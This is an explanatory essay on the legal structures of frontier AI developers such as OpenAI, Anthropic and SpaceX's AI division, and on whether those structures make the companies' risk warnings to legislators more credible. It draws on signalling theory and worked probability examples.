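# How the governance structure of AI companies affects their credibility in policy debates

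## Who owns and controls the main AI companies

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of what people know about the risks of these models comes from the developers, whose staff train the models, test them before release and monitor how customers use and misuse them. Outside researchers mostly rely on whatever access the companies grant. A legislator who wants to know whether next year's model could help someone break into a power grid will therefore eventually have to ask the company that sells it.

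The people who own and control a frontier AI developer always have a stake in what legislators believe. A new law may cost the company money, or cost its smaller rivals more. Alarming test results may frighten customers away, or impress investors with how powerful the product is. People disagree about which effect is stronger.

Credibility is the weight a listener has reason to give a speaker's claim. It depends on what the speaker knows and on the speaker's motive to report it truthfully, and a speaker can have one without the other. An academic with no shares in an AI company may never have seen its unreleased models, while an engineer who trained them may hold shares worth millions. Legislators have to judge credibility when executives testify or lobbyists send them drafts, regulators when they rely on a company's own test results, and journalists when they choose whose warnings to print.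 The public has to judge it too, with less time and information than the others.

Disputes over AI developers' credibility are mostly about their motives, since hardly anyone denies their expertise. Several developers have adopted unusual legal structures that limit what investors can make them do, and they cite those structures when they ask for trust. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement of its present structure, OpenAI claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

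A company's legal form affects its public statements fairly directly. Whoever appoints the directors can usually replace them, the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what the company tells a Senate committee. So it matters who appoints the directors, to whom they owe legal duties, and who can sue when they neglect those duties.

In an ordinary business corporation, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. Microsoft is the clearest example among the big AI companies. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, and in most American states someone who holds only a few shares can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach those duties. Courts seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so directors have considerable room to spend money on safety if they can connect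 it to the company's long-run value. They cannot openly put the public ahead of the shareholders. Each of the forms below changes part of this arrangement.

### Nonprofits and capped profits

A nonprofit has no owners, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors commonly choose their own successors and owe their duties to the organisation's charitable purpose. Because it has no shareholders who could sue, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who supervises charities. Members of the public generally have no standing to sue, even where the charity exists for their benefit.

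OpenAI began this way in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, OpenAI's founders thought a charity the best vehicle for building safe AI free of profit incentives. But a charity cannot sell shares, and training large models costs a great deal of money. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a subsidiary of a new kind, the capped-profit company. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI announced a multiple of 100 for its first outside investors, so a stake of $10 million could bring in at most $1 billion. (The Future of Life Institute judged the size of the cap "not transparent".)

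The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and investors accepted terms that ranked the mission above profit. The investors could enforce their contracts but had little say in choosing directors. If the board neglected the mission, the attorney general was still the main person who could act.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on returns. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Microsoft, the venture capital funds, the employees and the nonprofit itself now all hold ordinary equity, whose value rises in proportion with the company's. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI states in *Our structure* that the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace directors at any time. An earlier nonprofit board used its power in 2023 to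 dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned a few days later.

Only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, but others can also dismiss them, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan to end nonprofit control. The two boards are also largely the same people, so the Foundation's directors mostly appoint themselves to run the company. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director also took a seat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, who attends Group meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation has since given the same position to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI. Two finance executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, according to a separate Foundation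 announcement.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

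Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) elect the directors as they would in any other corporation, unless the charter provides otherwise. The PBC form does change the directors' duty, but less than the name might suggest.

Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires a PBC's board to balance competing interests but does not require any particular result. Suppose a board has to decide whether to hold back a profitable model for six months of extra safety tests. If the directors inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve, they have done their duty whether they hold the model back or release it. A cautious board therefore does not have to claim that the delay is good for the share price. Anthropic uses this freedom when it warns investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or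 abandon business opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* recounts.

(OpenAI's own summary of the form is somewhat stronger than the statute. It describes a PBC as a company that must "advance its stated mission". The default rule in Delaware is the balancing duty, though OpenAI also made commitments on safety to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.)

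People who have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by what the company does can't enforce the balancing requirement either. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty merely for that reason. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing. For a company on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

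Those two figures are very far apart for companies of this size. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares are enough to sue. OpenAI is still private, and at the $1.25 trillion valuation of its latest financing, a 2% holding is worth about $25 billion, so only its largest investors could bring such a suit alone. A stock market listing would lower the threshold for the others. All the potential plaintiffs are investors, including any who might sue for the sake of the mission.

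A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit. Delaware law does not require it to publish the report or have a third party check it, though its charter can require both.

A company can also give up its public benefit corporation status. In Delaware, a majority of the shareholders' votes can end it unless the charter sets a higher bar. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, then a Nevada corporation, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the form) in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

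### A trust with board seats

Under the PBC form, shareholders appoint directors unless the company's charter gives that power to someone else. Anthropic's charter gives it in part to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers for the trust, explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, whose only real function is to elect directors, and that the number of seats they fill was to rise in stages. When the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

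Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a purpose trust. Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, who can complain to a court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a purpose instead, in this case the one stated in Anthropic's charter, so someone else needs the power to enforce the trust. Delaware law allows the trust document to name that person or group.

The trustees owe their duties to the trust's purpose, but the directors they elect owe theirs to the company and its balance of interests, like every other director of a PBC. These directors take no orders from the trust. The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can replace the directors they elected with others who might dismiss him.

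The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are both mission guardians, bodies that can put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' wishes, but their financial stakes differ greatly. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The trust's Class T shares carry no right to any money.

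### Founder-controlled public companies

The remaining form is the founder-controlled company, where no one is charged with protecting a mission. The founders hold special shares, usually with ten votes each, that let them decide shareholder votes even if they own a minority of the company. If a founder holds all of those shares and the public holds shares with one vote each, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of all shares, about 9%, to outvote everyone else.

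Formally, the directors have the same duties as those of an ordinary corporation, and they owe them to all the shareholders. But the founder decides who the directors are. Under Nasdaq's rules, a company is a "controlled company" if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations.

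SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in 2026 and went public later that year. *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* (Dastin, Kerber and Wang, 2026) reports that SpaceX planned to keep controlled-company status and told investors that only its audit committee had to consist entirely of independent directors. It cites a 2024 count in which insiders held a majority of board seats at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, has the same status but has kept mostly independent directors.

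Musk controls 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Its shareholders also have less access to the courts than most. The filing excerpts in Reuters' *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* include terms that send certain disputes to private arbitration and restrict where shareholders can bring claims.

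Control of Anthropic is split between its co-founders and a trust. Through a company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic is also a controlled company, but for a different reason. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes that status to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

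### The position in December 2026

| Company | Legal form | Who picks the board | Main investors | Stated mission | Publicly traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | Microsoft about 27%, the Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025, before later funding rounds) | To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | No; filed confidentially in June 2026 |
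| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote for the rest | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, both without votes | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Yes, Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent is Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes | Page, Brin and large fund managers | Google DeepMind: to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Yes, through Alphabet |
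| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Zuckerberg and large fund managers | To build the future of human connection and the technology behind it | Yes, Nasdaq |
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders, one vote per share | Large fund managers | To empower every person and organisation to achieve more | Yes, Nasdaq |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | Musk, with 85% of the votes | Musk; Valor Equity Partners 7.3% before the listing | SpaceX: to make life multiplanetary; xAI's was to understand the universe | Yes, through SpaceX, since 2026 |

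OpenAI's entry is the most likely to change. The company confirmed in June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a share offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator review the draft before investors see it, so OpenAI does not yet have a public prospectus to compare with those of Anthropic and SpaceX. OpenAI said at the time that a listing might be "a while" off because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. Altman repeated in a September interview that he would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By early December, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had told staff in a memo that OpenAI would become a public company, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi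 tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). The company plans to list in 2027 but has not set a date.

The shareholdings in OpenAI's row are also out of date by an unknown amount. OpenAI has since completed a $122 billion funding round, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market* notes, and has raised more money after that. New shares reduce each existing holder's percentage unless that holder buys a proportional part of them. A smaller percentage does not by itself weaken the Foundation's power to appoint the board, because that power rests on special voting and governance rights.

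Several companies appear, or could appear, in more than one row. Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models and owns more than an eighth of it. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic through a private placement alongside its public offering. The figures come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which adds that Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. A 12% cap on Amazon's holding currently prevents it from doing so.

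Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they have no part in electing its directors, but they also have large commercial ties to the company. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

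SpaceX has similar ties. Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing* lists Donald Harrison, a Google executive, and Antonio Gracias, the founder of Valor, among its directors. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's Grok, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years to use a data centre in Tennessee.

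## The case that structure earns a company a hearing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that outsiders can trust them more than an ordinary company because investors have less power over them. If they are right, a legislator should give their statements about AI risk more weight than the same statements from a company whose shareholders choose the board.

### The companies' own argument

OpenAI made this argument on its first day. *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), by two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced a charity that would develop AI for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said that it was hard to predict when AI would reach human level, and that it would then be important to have a leading laboratory able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gave this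 commitment some legal force. According to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, the certificate irrevocably dedicated the organisation's property to research on safe AI and barred directors and other private persons from taking any of the income or assets.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, a commitment few investors would welcome. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for helping would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.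 OpenAI argued that it had to build advanced AI itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to deal with AGI's effects on society.

The argument had to change when OpenAI took on investors in 2019, because the company now had financial obligations. People could now profit from OpenAI, but they were not supposed to make decisions in which their profits conflicted with the mission. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described safeguards beyond the cap on returns. Agreements with investors and employees opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake at a time, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including over payouts. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings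 over the years and found that the 2015 phrase about financial return was still there in 2018 and 2019.

Altman cited these safeguards to Congress in 2023, and OpenAI's critics have used much the same reasoning. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the plan to end nonprofit control, describes that control as a way to use market forces without letting them override the charity's purpose.

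Billy Perrigo reported in Time in 2024 that Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI, where Amodei had written most of the charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) starts from the concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that a transaction imposes on someone who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they pay or receive, but the general public can't. Directors answer to the stockholders and often receive part of their pay in shares. This arrangement serves the public worse as externalities grow, and Anthropic thought AI might create larger ones than any earlier technology.

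According to Anthropic, public benefit corporation status solves only part of this problem. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told Time that the status is "a flexibility, not a mandate." Anthropic created the trust to add the pressure that the status lacks, since directors chosen by people without shares have a reason to care what those people think.

In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the arrangement to others. It expected trustees to involve themselves in rare, important decisions rather than ordinary business. One example was whether to evaluate a model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush it to market.

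Most of this concerns what a company does with its models. Applying it to what a company tells legislators requires one more, fairly small inference. A board that can delay a profitable model without fearing its investors can also let its chief executive say something in a Senate hearing that hurts sales.

Amodei took that step in October 2025, after David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). Regulatory capture means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei replied that the company speaks openly about policy "because we are a public benefit corporation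 with a mission", and because it wants to keep America ahead in AI.

He did not mention the trust, which is odd, since it is the stronger of the company's two safeguards. Most of the statement was about Anthropic's work with the government, its agreement with the administration, its preference for a national AI standard and the political neutrality of its models. But two of his points were about money that Anthropic had given up or would give up. There were products it would not build even if they made money. It was the only frontier developer that refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, he wrote, and it lost significant short-term revenue as a result. He also pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic had supported the bill and had proposed an early version of its exemption for companies with less than $500 million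 in annual revenue, which is hard to square with a plan to crush startups. (It is easier to square with a plan to burden large competitors, but Anthropic has to comply with the law too.)

### Why people trust nonprofits

The best-known theory of why people would trust a company for its legal form comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) argues that nonprofits do well in industries such as hospitals, nursing homes and colleges because buyers there can't judge what they are getting, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A family can't see how a nursing home treats their grandmother at night, so the owner of a for-profit home could hire too few nurses and keep the savings. The people who control a nonprofit can't take its surplus for themselves, so they gain less from understaffing.

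A frontier AI developer knows how its unreleased models behave, and a legislator can't easily check what it says about them. If nobody who controls the company can profit personally from a misleading answer, the legislator has less reason to expect one.

However, Hansmann's condition fully applied only to OpenAI's original form. Anthropic's founders and investors can profit from their shares, as can OpenAI's employees and investors. The OpenAI Foundation's directors still may not distribute its assets to themselves, but the foundation has a 26% stake in the company and so has reason to want a high share price. Only Anthropic's trust comes close to meeting the condition, and it chooses directors but does not run the company.

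Scholars also disagree about whether Hansmann was right. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) point out that nonprofits control successful companies in industries where buyers can judge quality well, such as Carlsberg in beer and IKEA in furniture. They also cite a 2008 study by Anup Malani and Guy David, which examined whether nonprofits mention their status in their advertising and concluded that the evidence counts against nonprofit status as a signal of quality.

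*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further. It first objects that nonprofit managers who can't take home the profits can still put in little effort, since poor service is less work than good service. That matters less for warnings about AI, because a lazy manager has no obvious reason to invent a danger. But it also argues that untrustworthy providers can adopt the nonprofit form as cheaply as trustworthy ones, or more cheaply, so buyers learn little from it. The same problem applies to AI companies, since one that cares only about profit can hire the same lawyers and write the same mission statement as one that doesn't.

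### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied a more general version of the legislator's problem, in which someone with information talks to someone who has to act on it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel considered "cheap talk", where the speaker loses nothing by talking and can't prove what they say. They found that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will give only a rough range, and that the listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

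Suppose, for example, that a risk lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a government wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk. A company knows the risk but wants the rules to be 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more. If the government believed exact figures, the company would overstate the risk by 0.1, so exact figures cannot be credible.

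Two vague messages can be credible. Suppose the company says "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government sets its rules at the middle of the range it has heard, which is 0.15 or 0.65. The company wants rules 0.1 stricter than the risk, so if the risk is exactly 0.3, it wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At any lower risk it prefers the result of saying "low", and at any higher risk the result of saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. But if it wanted rules at least 0.25 stricter than the risk, no dividing line would remove its reason to lie, and the government would do best to ignore what the company says.

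The case for structure fits this model well. A trust or a controlling charity would make a company's statements more informative if it narrowed the gap between the company's interests and the public's, say from 0.25 to 0.1.

In this example, a company that leans towards alarm also tells the government more when it reassures, because "low" narrows the risk to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. Lawyers rely on a similar idea when they give special weight to a statement against interest, a claim that is more credible because it harms the speaker if it is believed.

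A company can't show that its interests are close to the public's just by saying so. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that cheap talk conveys no information when every kind of speaker wants the same response. Every AI company wants legislators to trust it, whatever its motives, so any of them would say that its structure keeps it honest.

An action can convince people when talk cannot, if the action is harder for the wrong kind of actor to take. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, which Sobel uses as his main example, employers cannot observe ability but can see who has a degree. Studying is easier for able people, so if a degree is hard enough to get, only they will find it worthwhile. Employers can then infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. A costly signal is an act that lets others infer something about the actor in this way, because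 an actor with different aims would not find it worthwhile.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four kinds of cost: those incurred at the start, those that fall due later, those that can be recovered over time, and the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. In their view, Anthropic's willingness to give up a head start showed that it wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Toner was praising a competitor, since she sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

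OpenAI's profit cap was a much less clear signal. A limit of 100 times the original investment takes nothing from an investor who hopes to make ten times. A founder who privately thought AGI was a fantasy and only wanted to sound public-spirited could have accepted the cap without expecting to lose anything. Only people who believed OpenAI might become one of the most valuable companies in history would have expected to give up money. OpenAI did say that it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls the general problem fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

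### A worked example

Here is another example, with invented numbers, of how much difference motive can make. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some AI risk is serious, then hears a company warn about it.

A firm that profits from warning about a risk might warn 90% of the time when the risk is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. If the risk is real in 20 of 100 such situations, the firm would give 18 correct warnings and 48 false ones. Since 18 of the 66 warnings are correct, a listener who hears one should raise their estimate of the chance that the risk is real from 20% to about 27%.

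Now take a firm that has something to lose by warning. It warns 80% of the time if the risk is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, which gives 16 correct warnings and 8 false ones. The listener's estimate should rise to about 67%. This firm is slightly less likely to warn about a real danger, but its warnings deserve more weight because it rarely warns about dangers that aren't there.

A real listener does not know which kind of firm is speaking. Suppose the listener gives even odds that a company's unusual structure makes it the second kind. A warning from that company should then raise the estimate to about 38%, much closer to 27% than to 67%. The firm that profits from warning warns far more often, so hearing the warning should also raise the listener's estimate of the chance that this company profits from warning, from 50% to 73%.

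Small doubts about the structure therefore matter a lot. Even a listener who is 90% sure that it works should only reach about 57%.

An estimate of 38% is still nearly twice the original 20%. The most defensible case for structure is roughly that this increase gives the legislator good reason to hold a hearing and ask for the test results, though not to simply believe the company. Evidence that outsiders can check doesn't depend on the company's motives in the way that its own assurances do.

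The same reasoning applies to a firm that reassures. Suppose a firm profits from calling a risk minor, as many firms with a product to sell do, and does so 90% of the time when the risk is minor and 60% of the time when it is serious. A listener who starts with a 20% estimate that the risk is serious should lower it only to about 14% after hearing the reassurance. If reassuring people instead cost the firm money, and it did so 80% of the time when the risk was minor and 10% when it was serious, the estimate should fall to about 3%. If the listener thinks the firm is equally likely to be of either kind, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

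So a company's credibility depends on what it is claiming. Anthropic's warnings should be judged separately from its reassurances, because it has an obvious motive to tell customers that a new model is safe enough to sell. The same is true of the companies' critics. An advocacy group that raises money by warning about AI has a motive to warn, so it deserves more attention when it admits that a danger was exaggerated.

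### What the case needs

The case first requires a binding structure, one that changes what the company does when investors want something else. A mission statement alone does not do that. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both quote OpenAI's founders as originally wanting AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely". Anyone with access to a website can make a change like that, whereas changing a company's charter takes formal votes.

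Stockholder votes can also undo a structure. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A trustee may not stay independent of the company, either. Anthropic announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee and later hired him as its chief global affairs officer.

The warning must also cost the company something. If a warning is profitable, a company that cares only about money will issue it too, so a listener can't tell from the warning whether the company cares about anything else, even if its structure works perfectly.

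A company's warning that seems to hurt its own interests is more convincing if its governance structure is binding. When investors control the company, a listener should wonder why the directors allowed the warning. Perhaps it is less damaging than it looks, or the company expects to gain later. If the board does not depend on investors, a more innocent explanation is that the directors were willing to accept the harm.

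*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals over AI, similarly distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which are actions that make a feared option difficult or impossible to take. A binding trust would be a partial guarantee of this kind, because investors could no longer simply replace a majority of the board with directors who shared their priorities.

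Anthropic has lost government business in a dispute with the Department of War. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes Amodei's attempt in December 2025 to mend strained relations with the White House. His October statement had listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the department among the company's government work. By March 2026 the department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut off commercial ties, as The Information's *AI Agenda* reported. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a later directive telling agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, which some experts linked to this dispute. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for its stated principles. But it was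 about limits on how the government could use Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about whether the company's risk warnings are sincere.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release the model to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model, and a company that did not believe its own warning would have had less reason to do that.

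Anthropic gave up this revenue for about two months. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, saying it was now confident in new guardrails. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. The guardrails may well have been ready by then. Still, the April warning deserves more weight than the June reassurance, because the warning cost Anthropic revenue and the reassurance earned it some.

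### When a reputation for safety pays

One objection is that warnings may not hurt a company's business at all, because a reputation for safety sells products and attracts staff. The companies' own statements support this. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success were "often strongly synergistic". In his reply to Sacks, Amodei boasted that annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months while the company deployed AI responsibly. Brockman and Sutskever ended their 2019 account of the profit cap by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and in 2015 they had hoped that OpenAI's goal and structure would be "what matters most to the best in the field".

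The recruiting advantage could be large. In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a summary of their theory, Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose motivates employees and can partly replace pay in shares. Companies that compete for a small number of very expensive researchers would value that even if their directors had no interest in the purpose.

But a signal can benefit its sender and still be informative. In Spence's model, graduates get degrees because the extra earnings exceed the cost, and the degree is informative because less able people would find it too hard to earn. Likewise, showing that Anthropic benefits from looking careful isn't enough to discredit its warnings. The objection succeeds only if a company that didn't care about safety could issue the same warnings and benefit just as much.

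A company could probably benefit from general warnings. Saying that advanced AI may be dangerous does the company little harm, commits it to nothing and suggests that its products are powerful. If the hope of such benefits led the second firm in the worked example to warn 30% of the time when the risk isn't real, up from 10%, its warning would raise the listener's estimate to 40% instead of 67%.

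Specific statements are harder to dismiss as marketing. If a company reports that a model it already sells has failed a safety test, customers may leave. If it supports a law with penalties it might have to pay, it takes a risk that a careless company would rather avoid. A legislator judging how credible a warning is can ask what the company would lose if everyone believed it.

Reputation also gives a company a reason to be accurate, since one exposed falsehood could make people doubt everything else it says. But that reason holds only while the company has more to gain from being believed later than from lying now. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 economic model by Sobel in which a speaker may be more honest over repeated conversations to build credibility. A company that planned to mislead legislators once, over the law that mattered most to it, would have the same reason to be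 honest until then.

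## The case that risk warnings serve the companies' interests

Many critics of the AI companies think the warnings are a way to make money. Some oppose heavy regulation, and they expect frightened legislators to write rules that only the largest developers can afford. Others want more regulation of harms that AI already causes, and they think talk of future catastrophe distracts from those harms. If either group is right, a company's warning deserves less weight than it seems to, regardless of who appoints its board.

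### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, posted an essay about being hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

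Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress was slow to act. He thought simple rules with thresholds that protect startups could help the whole industry, and he compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he thought had been imposed on nuclear power. Clark was openly stating a business interest in avoiding strict rules, but Sacks had accused the company of seeking them.

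The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that it started again on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense".

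Sacks repeated his charge and argued that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In his view, companies would have to wait for their models to be tested and approved, and the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He also thinks Amodei wants to keep frontier AI in a few hands because it is so powerful. Sacks agrees that it is powerful but thinks this is a reason not to centralise it.

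Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of those it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing, which open models do not remove because someone still has to pay to train and run them.

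Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow food safety and labour rules that large chains probably find easier to meet. He adds that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. These comparisons show that regulation and competition can coexist, but they are weak evidence about a licensing system for frontier models, because opening a restaurant does not cost billions of dollars.

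### How safety rules could protect large developers

Sacks's accusation draws on economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and has it designed for its benefit. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the theory to AI, arguing that a company with billions of dollars at stake will spend heavily to shape a law, while each voter has so little at stake that few will read it.

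The simplest way for a rule to favour large companies is to impose fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in testers, lawyers and auditors. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would pay about 0.03% of that. A startup with revenue of $40 million would pay half of its revenue. Anthropic could support such a law and lose almost nothing, while the startup might close or sell itself to a larger company.

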